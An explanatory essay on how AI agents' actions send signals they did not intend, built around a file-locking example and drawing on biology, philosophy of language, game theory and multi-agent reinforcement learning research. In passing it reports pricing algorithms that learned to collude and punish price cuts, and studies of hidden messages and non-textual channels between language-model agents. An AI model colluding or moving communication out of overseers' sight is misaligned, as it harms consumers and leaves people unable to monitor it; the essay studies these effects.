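# When an AI agent's actions carry signals it did not intend to send

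## What is an unintended signal?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as editing files, placing orders, sending messages or steering a robot arm. People and other programs often see those actions and draw conclusions about what the agent is trying to achieve and what it will do next. If the agent did not intend to prompt those conclusions, it has sent an unintended signal. Biologists, philosophers of language and political scientists developed most of the vocabulary for this long before such agents existed, though they do not all use the words in the same way.

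Suppose an agent is converting a shared file to a new format. The conversion will fail if anyone edits the file partway through, so the agent locks it for forty minutes. During that time, a colleague tries to save a change and gets an error. She decides the agent is pushing her out of the project, makes a private copy and asks an administrator to cut the agent's permissions. The colleague could as easily be another agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which agents with clashing tasks quickly assumed the others were impeding them on purpose.

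The colleague is an observer, meaning any person or machine that sees an agent's action and may draw conclusions from it. She is trying to work out the agent's type, which is the game theory term for a hidden fact about a player, such as its goal or its hostility. A signal, in the broadest sense, is an action that changes what an observer believes about the agent that took it. The lock was a signal because it changed what the colleague believed about the agent. Her new belief did not have to be true, and the agent did not have to want her to hold it. The signal was unintended because the agent was not trying to change her beliefs.

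### Signals, cues and indices

Biologists define signals more strictly. *Signaling* (Smaldino, 2024) quotes John Maynard Smith and David Harper's definition of a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. A trait that others can exploit but that brings its owner no such benefit is only a cue. For example, an injured deer's limp is a cue because it helps a wolf pick the deer out of the herd but does not help the deer.

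Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, distinguishes signals, cues and coercion by whether the sender's behaviour evolved to affect the receiver and whether the receiver's response evolved to be affected by that behaviour. Both are true of a signal. With a cue, only the receiver has adapted, and with coercion, only the sender has. A shove, for example, moves another animal even if that animal has no evolved response to shoves.

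The biologists' standard does not require an animal to have anything in mind, which makes it appealing to apply to machines. Smaldino points out that learning can play the role of natural selection, so one could ask whether an agent's training favoured an action because of its effect on observers. In the file case, training favoured locking because locked files come out intact, not because of any effect on observers, so by this standard the lock is at most a cue. The comparison with the deer is not exact, though, because the colleague, unlike the wolf, draws the wrong conclusion.

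Cues can turn into signals. Smit gives the example of dogs, which presumably first bared their teeth because they were about to bite. Animals that noticed could flee in time. Selection then acted on both the dogs and the animals they threatened, and teeth-baring became a threat display. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) describes a similar path for traits that began as by-products of an animal's quality. A lock could become a signal in the same way if colleagues back off whenever they meet one and training happens to reward the agent for being left undisturbed.

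In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) define communication as explicit when the sender deliberately tries to share specific information. Implicit communication conveys information that is inherent in the sender's behaviour but not deliberately communicated. For example, a robot communicates explicitly when it nods to answer a question, and implicitly when a person watches its eyes to find out what interests it.

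Their robot, Leonardo, shows that this distinction is hard to draw. In one condition, it looked at whatever button a person pointed to, because the engineers wanted people to notice. The robot's implicit communication was therefore deliberate on its designers' part. In the other condition, Leonardo mostly stared straight ahead. People often looked confused and tried to catch its eye, so a missing reaction can also be a signal.

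Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, object that the distinction depends on intent, so applying it to artificial agents would require ascribing human-like mental states to them and giving them the ability to reason about each other's. They instead study "implicit signals", which they define as signals that an agent's physical position generates and that its teammates passively observe. This definition works for an experiment, but it leaves out what the agent was trying to do.

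Philosophers of language were the first to ask this question. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes two uses of the word "mean". Spots on the skin mean measles, and if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean measles. Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, and they still mean that when the conductor has miscounted. This is non-natural meaning, and it requires someone who means something by the act.

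Grice concluded that a person means something by an act, roughly, when he intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. A murderer who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to believe something, but he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, because the trick works only if the detective misses the intention. Showing someone evidence openly is not enough either. If someone shows a husband a photograph of his wife with a lover, the photograph can convince him whether or not he grasps why he is seeing it. A drawing of the same scene would convince him only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something, so the person showing it means something by it.

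In one of Grice's examples, a policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving at the driver, and only the wave depends on the driver recognising what the policeman wants. The locked file is much like the policeman standing in the road, because it would have kept the colleague out even if she had thought it was a software fault. She would be wrong to read the lock as a message. She would also be wrong to read it as a symptom of hostility, because a natural sign of hostility requires a hostile agent. A false unintended signal therefore has no meaning in either of Grice's senses, however large its effects.

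Some philosophers reject the view that meaning depends on the speaker's intentions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* sketches two alternatives, one based on the function that expressions serve and the other on social norms. Under the social-norm approach, if everybody in an office locks a file to tell others to keep away, the agent may well have told the colleague to keep away, whatever it was computing at the time.

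Scholars of international politics worry about deception, so their categories depend on what an actor can fake. In *Robert Jervis*, a profile from 2000, Snyder credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with distinguishing signals from indices. Signals are declarations of intention that an actor can make easily. Indices are evidence of how the actor will behave that is too demanding, or too much part of the actor's basic make-up, to fake. (Snyder equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals.) Biologists use "index" a little differently, for a kind of signal that the sender's body makes hard to fake. Smaldino's example is a bouncer flexing his biceps.

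Jervis's distinction helps explain why unintended signals can be so convincing. If the agent had sent the colleague a friendly note, she might have discounted it, since a hostile agent could send one too. The lock looks like an index because nobody seems to have staged it for her, so she treats it as evidence of what the agent is really like.

### Three senses of "unintended"

The agent may not have represented the colleague at all. Its inputs were a file and an instruction. If nothing in its processing represented another person's beliefs, it could not have tried to influence them or to avoid influencing them.

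Or the agent may have wrongly predicted how the colleague would react. Perhaps everyone in its training data locks files before converting them, so it expected her to think nothing of it. It may even have intended a signal, such as "busy, back soon", and she understood a different one.

The remaining, less innocent possibility is that the agent predicted she would take the lock as an attack, though it wasn't trying to make her think so. It locked the file anyway because its task objective (the reward or instruction it had to pursue) gave her opinion no weight.

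These cases look identical to the colleague, but each needs a different fix. An agent that ignores observers needs a model of them, and one that mispredicts them needs a better model. If the agent foresees how its action will be read and acts anyway, better predictions will not help, because the problem is its goals.

One can also doubt whether a foreseen effect is unintended. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, where the actor wants the result, from indirect intent, which also covers side effects the actor knows are almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance may not want to kill the passengers, but under the wider definition he intends their deaths. A misreading that an agent foresees is unintended only in the sense that the agent does not directly intend it.

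### What can count as intention in a machine

All three senses assume that we can say what a machine aims at. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without reference to consciousness. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants, but she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were guaranteed the money, so he intends to get the money. But he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

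In symbols, let π be the policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions) that the agent follows, π′ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y the outcome in question. The central condition is that for some π′

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held at the value it has under π].

To apply this to the file with invented numbers, suppose a finished conversion is worth 10 to the agent, locking the file subtracts 1, and a conversion without a lock always fails. Locking then yields 9 and leaving the file open yields 0. If the conversion were guaranteed to succeed with the file open, leaving it open would yield 10 and the agent would no longer lock it, so the agent intended to finish the conversion. If the colleague were instead guaranteed to feel attacked with the file open, leaving it open would still yield 0 and the agent would still lock it, so alarming her was not part of its reason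 for locking.

An agent can act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to seem a good person to her friends and to get the tax deduction, and that no single benefit would be enough on its own. They therefore consider outcomes together, and look for the smallest set that would make the alternative just as good. That set includes seeming good, so Alice intends it, but leaves out side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter. An agent that locks a file partly to protect its work and partly to warn a colleague off also intends the warning.

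The agent's beliefs matter too. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car from nerves and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

A trained system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test of intention, which checks whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is brought about by other means. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which earlier researchers had trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. In another example, GPT-4, an OpenAI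 language model, told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. It recommended aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, so by this test it had intended to get him medical help.

In principle, the same test would work on the lock. A tester could tell the agent that the colleague already thinks it is hostile and that nothing will change her mind, then see whether it still locks the file. If it does, her belief was not one of its reasons for locking the file.

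In practice, the intervention can change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. On a naive reading, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him, but Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, or the mention of C-4 may have shifted its trade-off between being helpful and being harmless. Telling an agent that a colleague thinks it hostile could likewise change its behaviour even if it never intended to signal hostility. The behavioural test is sure to match the belief-based definition only if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain, and these are strong assumptions to make about a language model.

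The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) measures how well a policy serves a given end. It defines "agency" as the difference between the highest and lowest probability with which the agent could bring the end about. The "intention quotient" places the actual policy on that range, from 0 for a policy that makes the end as unlikely as possible to 1 for one that makes it as likely as possible. If the range runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and the policy reaches the end with probability 0.7, the agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.75. A low quotient is decent evidence that the agent did not intend the end, but a high one is weaker evidence that it did, because side effects can also score high. For example, if nothing alarms the colleague more reliably than a lock, then locking scores near 1 for "alarm the colleague".

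In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring whole systems from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, then averaging the five scores to guide how much human oversight a system needs. They have not yet tested the scheme. Even if it works, it would not show whether a particular signal was intended, because a system that scores high for organised pursuit of goals can still send signals it never aimed at. The definition by Ward and colleagues is the most useful of the three for a single action and a single belief.

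### Where the misreading happens

The colleague may have reasoned impeccably. Say that before the lock she put the probability of a hostile agent at 0.1. She thinks that a hostile agent would lock the file with probability 0.6 and a benign one with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

P(hostile | lock) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4.

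Of every 100 such agents, 10 are hostile and 90 are benign. Six of the hostile agents and nine of the benign ones lock the file, so six of the 15 agents that lock it are hostile.

But suppose that benign agents which optimise for a clean conversion actually lock the file with probability 0.6. The calculation becomes 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.1, the same as her prior. Both types lock the file equally often, so the lock gives her no information about which type she is facing. Her prior and arithmetic were correct, but she was wrong about how benign agents behave. She may well have based that assumption on human colleagues, who would usually ask first. The error compounds if the agent locks the file again and she counts this as independent evidence. Her belief then rises to 0.8, while the correct answer is still 0.1.

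Jervis described a similar habit among political leaders. In Snyder's summary, leaders overestimate how far their opponents intend the harm they cause, and underestimate how far those opponents are reacting to what the leaders themselves do. In the terms of the example, they set the benign probability too low. This habit helps to aggravate the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself leave others less secure.

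"Hostile" is still a coarse conclusion, because what the colleague does next depends on what she thinks the lock signals. If she reads it as a statement of intent, she expects the agent to keep taking over the file whatever she does, so she saves a copy. If she reads it as a threat, she expects the agent to damage her work only if she touches the file. If she reads it as a commitment, an act that binds the agent's later choices, she expects the file to stay locked until the conversion is done, even if unlocking it early would suit the agent better, and she plans her afternoon around that.

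If she took the lock as a statement of intent, she finds out her mistake as soon as the agent unlocks the file and moves on to something else. If she took it as a commitment, she may have arranged her day around it, so when the agent unlocks the file early to let another job through, she thinks it has broken a promise, though it never made one. If she took it as a threat, her mistake is probably the hardest to correct, because she stays away from the file and her work comes to no harm, just as it would if the threat had been real.

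## Why do agents trained on a task send signals they do not intend?

Many AI agents learn their policies through reinforcement learning. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing. A training program then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to divide up the problem, in which the agent is the part that makes decisions and everything else is its environment, including its own body and any other agents.

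When several agents learn together, each is part of the others' environment. If one agent's move provokes another agent, the first finds out only through what it observes next and its reward. It can learn from these without working out how the other agent interpreted the move.

Developers train language models this way too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) credits much of the recent progress in agents to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the result. In the earlier file conversion example, the program might check whether the new file opens and has all its contents, so the colleague's opinion of the lock would not affect the score.

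### Task payoff and belief effect

When someone is watching, an action has consequences for the task and also for what the observer does later. The value of an action a can be written as

value(a) = u(a) + V(b_a)

where u(a) is the task payoff, b_a is the observer's belief about the agent's type after seeing a, and V(b_a) is what the agent later gains or loses because the observer holds that belief.

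Economists divide up human motives in a similar way. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole propose a model in which people who do good deeds care about the deed itself, any material reward and their reputation. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) provides the mathematics for a machine planner that tracks both the physical world and the other agent's beliefs. After each step, the planner estimates what the other agent observed and updates its estimate of those beliefs, so its ordinary planning includes how its actions affect them.

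Suppose the file-converting agent now has an alternative to the lock, which it lacked in the earlier calculation. Action A is to lock the file, and action B is to convert a copy and merge in whatever the colleague changed in the meantime. Merging is a nuisance, so A pays 10 and B pays 9. On the colleague's earlier estimates, seeing A raises her belief that the agent is hostile from 0.1 to 0.4. Since she expects hostile agents to choose B with probability 0.4 and benign ones with probability 0.9, seeing B gives

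P(hostile | B) = (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.85 ≈ 0.05.

If her belief goes above 0.3, she has the agent's permissions cut, which costs it 8.

| Action | Task payoff | Her belief that the agent is hostile | Belief effect | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lock the file | 10 | 0.4 | −8 | 2 |
| B: convert a copy | 9 | 0.05 | 0 | 9 |

An agent trained where nobody reacts never encounters the loss of 8. It compares 10 with 9 and locks the file, gaining 1 on the task but losing 8 afterwards. If the colleague tolerated any suspicion below 0.5, locking the file would be the better choice and the unintended signal would do the agent no harm.

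### How training loses the belief effect

The simplest cause is that training included no observers. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) criticized developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues were describing agents that already deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet.

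An observer can also be present in training without affecting what the agent learns. If each training run ends when the file is converted, the colleague's complaint comes after the last reward. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an optimal myopic agent, one that cares only about its immediate reward, does not need to learn how its actions change the world. In much the same way, an agent scored only on the conversion does not need to learn how its actions affect the colleague.

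Other agents do train with observers, but the observers share their habits. In self-play, an agent's partners or opponents are copies of itself. If the agent often locks files, so do its copies, and a copy in the colleague's place would learn that locks are routine and carry on working. The agent would then learn that locking costs nothing, which is true among copies. (In card games such as Hanabi, copies can go further and turn ordinary moves into a private code.)

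*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested this with a game based on Overcooked, in which two players cook and serve soup together. Agents trained in self-play, meaning with copies of themselves, did very well when paired with those copies. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to work with that model. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker. The experiment measured how much soup each pair served, so it can't show how much of the problem came from agents misunderstanding people and how much from people misunderstanding agents.

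Knowing what a partner intends does not solve the problem by itself. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) studied agents trained together to spread out over a set of landmarks. Researchers could read from one agent's internal state which landmark another was heading for, so the agents had learned something about each other's intentions, but they still coordinated badly with agents they had not trained with.

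Random exploration is a different sort of cause, because the action may not reflect any preference. A learning agent has to try things out, and in a common scheme called ε-greedy, it acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. An observer sees the action but not whether it was random. Suppose that benign agents always prefer B and hostile ones always prefer A, but that both types toss a coin between the two 20% of the time. A benign agent then takes A 10% of the time and a hostile one 90% of the time. If an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is hostile, and she knows about the coin tosses, seeing A raises her estimate to 50%. If she thinks every action is a choice, she becomes certain that the agent is hostile.

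*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the general formula and shows that exploration makes an action less informative, even to an observer who makes no mistakes. But a random move can still reveal something. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) models two learners that each try a random direction in every round, and one also gets a noisy reading of the other's direction. The reading reveals what the other learner is trying out, though not its goals. Most deployed agents probably explore less than this. However, language models usually sample their output, so one may take an odd action that it would not repeat in the same situation.

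Some unintended signals arise because observers assume that agents have human motives. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people readily see agency and intention even in very simple non-human stimuli that behave in the right way. In an experiment for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who gave an AI system a harmless goal, which the system then pursued by harmful means, causing financial losses. They rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 67.9 on average and the user's at 38.1, and 26% of their explanations referred to intent or foreseeability.

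This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI had chosen the means and the user had not. A fairer comparison would have a human and a machine do the same thing. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) reports such an experiment, in which 59 people judged replies that did not fit the conversation. About half believed the replies came from an AI, and the rest believed they came from a human. The participants attributed 455 of the AI's replies to a misunderstanding, but only 177 of the human's. So people are sometimes more willing to excuse a machine. One plausible but tentative way to reconcile these findings is that a reply that makes no sense looks like a fault, while a harmful act that serves a goal looks like a decision. A lock that appears just as a colleague tries to save her work is closer to the second case.

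Instructions are also part of the reason, because someone who asks an agent to convert a file usually mentions only the file. A human assistant would understand that they shouldn't annoy the whole office while doing it. A language model may know this too, since people have written a lot about annoying colleagues, but that doesn't determine how much weight the agent gives it.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an example from the game Overcooked. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so training partners that optimise the game's reward only ever make onion soup. An agent trained with those partners then spoiled a human player's plan to make tomato soup. The player could easily see this as sabotage, but the reward counted soups and left out the player's tastes.

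Designers can make training account for what observers infer from an agent's actions. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) gave agents an extra reward based on what their partners came to believe about their private information. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents see their neighbours' assessments of other agents and learn to protect their own reputations. Designers could also train an agent against a reader model, which estimates what observers will infer from each action.

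Adding a term to the reward has its own problems. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023) argues that a single number is a poor way to handle conflicting objectives. In the file example, the gain of 10 and the loss of 8 are on the same scale only by assumption, and nobody knows how much of a colleague's trust a clean conversion is worth. Bénabou and Tirole point out that rewarding good deeds can also backfire, because it makes people doubt the motive behind them. If the colleague knows that the agent earns points for seeming friendly, she will learn less from its friendliness.

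### Does ordinary reward already teach this?

Silver and colleagues would say that a separate term is unnecessary. They hypothesise that maximising reward in a rich enough environment produces intelligence and its associated abilities, including social intelligence. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to learn to bluff about where it hid its nuts, and a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness has to learn to encourage children to make less mess. By the same reasoning, an agent that loses its permissions whenever it locks a file will learn not to lock files.

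This is correct but incomplete. Suppose a fraction p of training runs includes a colleague who retaliates. Locking then earns an average reward of 10 − 8p and copying earns 9, so the agent learns to copy once p is greater than 1/8. To learn this, the agent needs only one number for each action and no representation of the colleague or her beliefs.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) simulated pairs of firms that set prices using Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each situation. Each firm could choose from 20 prices and saw only the two prices from the previous round. Everything it learned about its rival was therefore stored in a table of 8,000 numbers (400 pairs of past prices times 20 possible next prices). After each round, the program took the number for the price it had just chosen in that situation and moved it 15% of the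 way towards that round's profit plus the discounted value of the best option in the next situation. If a price cut provoked the rival, the lower profits that followed gradually reduced the estimated value of cutting the price.

The firms learned to keep prices high. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel, their profits averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on costs. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, its rival punished it, and both then returned to the high price. In effect, each table contained information about how the other firm would respond to a price cut. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) likewise reports that learners can sustain high prices through reward and punishment.

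Eschenbaum and colleagues then paired each algorithm with one from another training run. The market was the same and the runs differed only in their random starting points, but profits fell to the competitive level. The algorithms had all learned to punish price cuts, but each original pair had its own way of doing so and of returning to the high price, so algorithms from different pairs failed to coordinate. Further learning restored much of the collusion, but it took so long that the researchers doubted it would be practical in a real market.

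The same could happen to the agent that learned to copy files. Suppose its next colleague works with confidential data and associates private copies with data theft. She expects hostile agents to copy with probability 0.6 and benign ones with probability 0.1. Copying now raises her suspicion to 0.4 and gives the agent a net payoff of 1, while locking would have given it 10. The agent learned to copy rather than lock, but it needed to learn to avoid whatever the person it is working with associates with hostile agents.

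A defender of ordinary reward can reply that the agent needed more varied partners. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this. The researchers trained an agent with a simple memory to play Overcooked with partners who differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent chose which job its partner did, and its reward depended only on the cooking. It learned to give partners the work they were good at, even when their combination of speeds was new to it. The researchers could also estimate a partner's speeds from the agent's memory, although they had not trained it to store this information.

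When the agent could not choose its partner's job, its memory held much less information about the partner, less even than the memory of an agent that had trained with only one partner. Meeting many kinds of partners is apparently not enough for an agent to learn about them if its actions don't affect what they do. Mon-Williams and colleagues studied what an agent learns about its partner's abilities, but they leave open whether such an agent would also learn how its partner sees it.

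The kind of variety among training partners also matters. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) tested agents in 96,000 episodes with partners, nearly all of whom the agents had never met. The results of two standard methods for training an agent against a population of partners depended on how those partners were produced. Agents trained with partners that reacted late and inconsistently, as people do, did not have this weakness, and they performed no worse with competent partners.

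There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent that does well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers the harder case in which the agent isn't told which environment it is in and has to keep that information in memory. An agent meeting a new colleague is in that position. If it does well with nearly every kind of colleague, it has presumably learned something about why they react as they do, which an agent that had only met one kind would not have needed to learn.

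So the disagreement is mostly about training environments. Reward can teach an agent how observers react to its actions if training includes enough different observers, the agent's actions affect them, and their reactions affect its score. The last condition is hard to meet. Hammond and colleagues note that when several agents are learning, it can be unclear whose action caused an outcome. If an administrator cuts the agent's permissions on Thursday, the agent has to connect this with a lock on Monday rather than with the dozens of things that it and everyone else did in between.

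### Private information and miscoordination

Hammond and colleagues call it "miscoordination" when agents share a goal but fail to act together. They tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models. Each model followed a sound convention, but the two conventions clashed. The researchers did not measure what either model inferred about the other.

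Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as agents get better at communicating, since agents with the same goal have no reason to lie to each other. They are less hopeful where interests differ and one side has private information. In their example, the seller of a good used car would like to tell the buyer that it is good, but the seller of a bad car would make the same claim. The buyer therefore cannot rely on the claim and may turn down a sale that would have benefited them both.

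An agent's type is private information that it may have an incentive to lie about, so the colleague could discount a friendly note even from an agent that knew exactly how the lock would look. Greater intelligence on both sides might not help, because the difficulty comes from that incentive.

Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents ways to reveal private information that others can verify. For instance, the agent could let the colleague read its instructions, if she could check that they were the real ones. Benign agents would then have a reason to show their instructions, and an agent that withheld them would look suspicious, even if it did so only because they contained a client's details.

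## How can one tell whether an action has signalled anything?

An outside observer of the file example would see an agent lock a file and a colleague make a private copy a few minutes later. The lock may have changed her opinion of the agent, but she may also have made the copy because she couldn't save, or because she makes one every Friday. Researchers who train agents to communicate have a similar problem, since two agents can exchange messages for thousands of rounds without the messages affecting what either agent does.

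*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses two tests. An agent shows positive signalling if the messages it sends depend on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour.

One way to measure such dependence is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be hostile or benign, and that it takes the action matching its type 90% of the time. An observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the type, as with a fair coin. After seeing the action, she should have

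−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

left, so the action carries about 0.53 bits of information about the type. But if she ignores the action, her belief stays at 50% and the mutual information between the action and her response is zero. In effect there was no signal, even though an attentive observer could have guessed the type correctly nine times out of ten.

The locked file is the reverse case, because the lock carried no information about hostility, yet the colleague reacted as if it did. A false unintended signal is therefore positive listening without positive signalling, at least about the type that the observer has in mind. (The lock did carry information about the agent's task.)

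### Signalling without listening

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each player picks an action and a table gives both players' payoffs. Before acting, the agents exchanged symbols that had no direct effect on the payoffs. When the payoffs changed at random every round, each agent's messages came to predict its own next action. In games with two actions per player, the mutual information between an agent's message and its action was 0.202, compared with about 0.001 for random messages.

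The researchers found this apparent sign of communication even when they trained agents whose messages never arrived. Each agent received a random symbol in place of the one its partner had sent, and the score was still 0.198, so the messages can't have become informative because they helped anyone. Lowe and colleagues traced the effect to the agents' use of the same internal layers to choose actions and messages. Those layers learned to sort situations by the action to take, and the messages reflected that sorting. When a separate network produced the messages, the score fell to 0.028.

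Lowe and colleagues propose a test for listening called the causal influence of communication. They pause a game, give the receiver each possible message in turn, and record how likely it is to take each action. They calculate the mutual information between message and action within that game, and average the results over many games.

It matters that the receiver's response to messages is measured separately in each game. If a sender always announces its action truthfully and a receiver always picks the best reply, the receiver's choice depends on both the message and the game's payoffs. Over many random games, each message is therefore followed by each of the receiver's actions equally often. A measure that pooled the games would be zero, even though the receiver used the message every time.

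In 89.3% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, the causal influence of the messages was within 2% of its minimum. The receivers were ignoring the messages, probably because they could already see both players' payoffs, which predicted the other agent's action nearly as well on their own. In the published figures, that minimum is 1.386, 1.792 or 2.303, depending on the size of the game, rather than zero. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages, so a score of 2.303 in the largest games means no influence.

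A cruder test is to blank out the messages and see whether the agents do worse. Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on this test because neural networks can fail on any unfamiliar input, so the agents may do worse even if the messages contained nothing useful. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) offers a stricter version of positive listening, which requires the receiver to respond differently to at least a set number of alternative messages.

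Examining only the messages would miss information conveyed outside them. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes agents that informed each other through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what they said.

### When the signal is an ordinary action

These tests were easy to run because the messages affected only whoever received them. Ordinary actions, including the moves agents use to signal to each other in pursuit games and Hanabi, also change the world. If a researcher compares days when the agent locks the file with days when it doesn't, the colleague will behave differently even if she has no opinion of the agent, because on some days she can't save her work. To isolate the signal, the researcher has to hold the physical effect fixed and vary what the observer believes.

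Economists have tested whether people's actions send signals. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that people rejected identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Since the money was the same, the most plausible explanation is that people were responding to what the offer implied about the proposer's intentions. A small share looks meaner if the proposer could have split the money evenly.

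The same design would work for the file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in 100 colleagues make a private copy when the file is unlocked, 40 when they believe a routine backup has locked it for forty minutes, and 65 when they believe the agent chose to lock it for that long. Of the 60 extra copies under the agent's lock, 35 come from being locked out and 25 from what people concluded about the agent. Someone who compared only the unlocked file with the agent's lock would wrongly attribute all 60 to the signal.

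A shared cause can also make an action look like a signal. A deadline could prompt the agent to lock the file and the colleague to make copies, even if she never notices the lock. Lowe and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the messages directly, and a researcher could likewise randomize when the agent locks the file.

### Tests on language-model agents

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) applies such tests to language models that exchange internal vectors instead of text. In one experiment, researchers swapped the fact in the sender's message for a different one. The receiver showed clear positive listening, changing its answer in 89.4% of cases and choosing the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%.

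Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, show that a message's overall effect can be a poor guide to whether it communicated anything. In one test, a 4-billion-parameter model solved school mathematics problems with or without a message from another agent. A message about the problem at hand lowered its accuracy by 1 percentage point, while a message about a different problem lowered it by 6.17 points. The content of the right message was therefore worth 5.17 points, which made up for most of the harm done by receiving a message at all. An action's physical effect and the effect of its signal could cancel out in the same way, and a researcher who measured only the total would conclude that the action had signalled nothing.

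Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying unintended signals in *When Numbers Start Talking*. They had pairs of agents based on four language models play 26,880 games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In some games, they told the agents to send each other numbers as messages. In others, they asked the agents for a random sequence without mentioning communication, then showed it to the partner. As a control, they inserted numbers from a random number generator.

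For each combination of model, game and assigned personalities, Buscemi and colleagues measured the mutual information between a player's action and the most common number it had received. In games played once, they found a significant link in 21 of 60 combinations when the agents were told to communicate, and in 23 of 57 when they were not. They found none in the 53 control combinations. Apparently the receivers responded to the numbers even when the senders had not been told to communicate.

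However, the agents wrote their numbers in turn, and both saw both sequences before acting, so the first agent's numbers could have influenced both its own action and its partner's reply. The reply would then be correlated with the action even if the first agent ignored the reply. The control doesn't rule this out, because the numbers in it didn't depend on what either agent had written. Replacing the reply with a different one, while keeping everything else the same, would rule it out.

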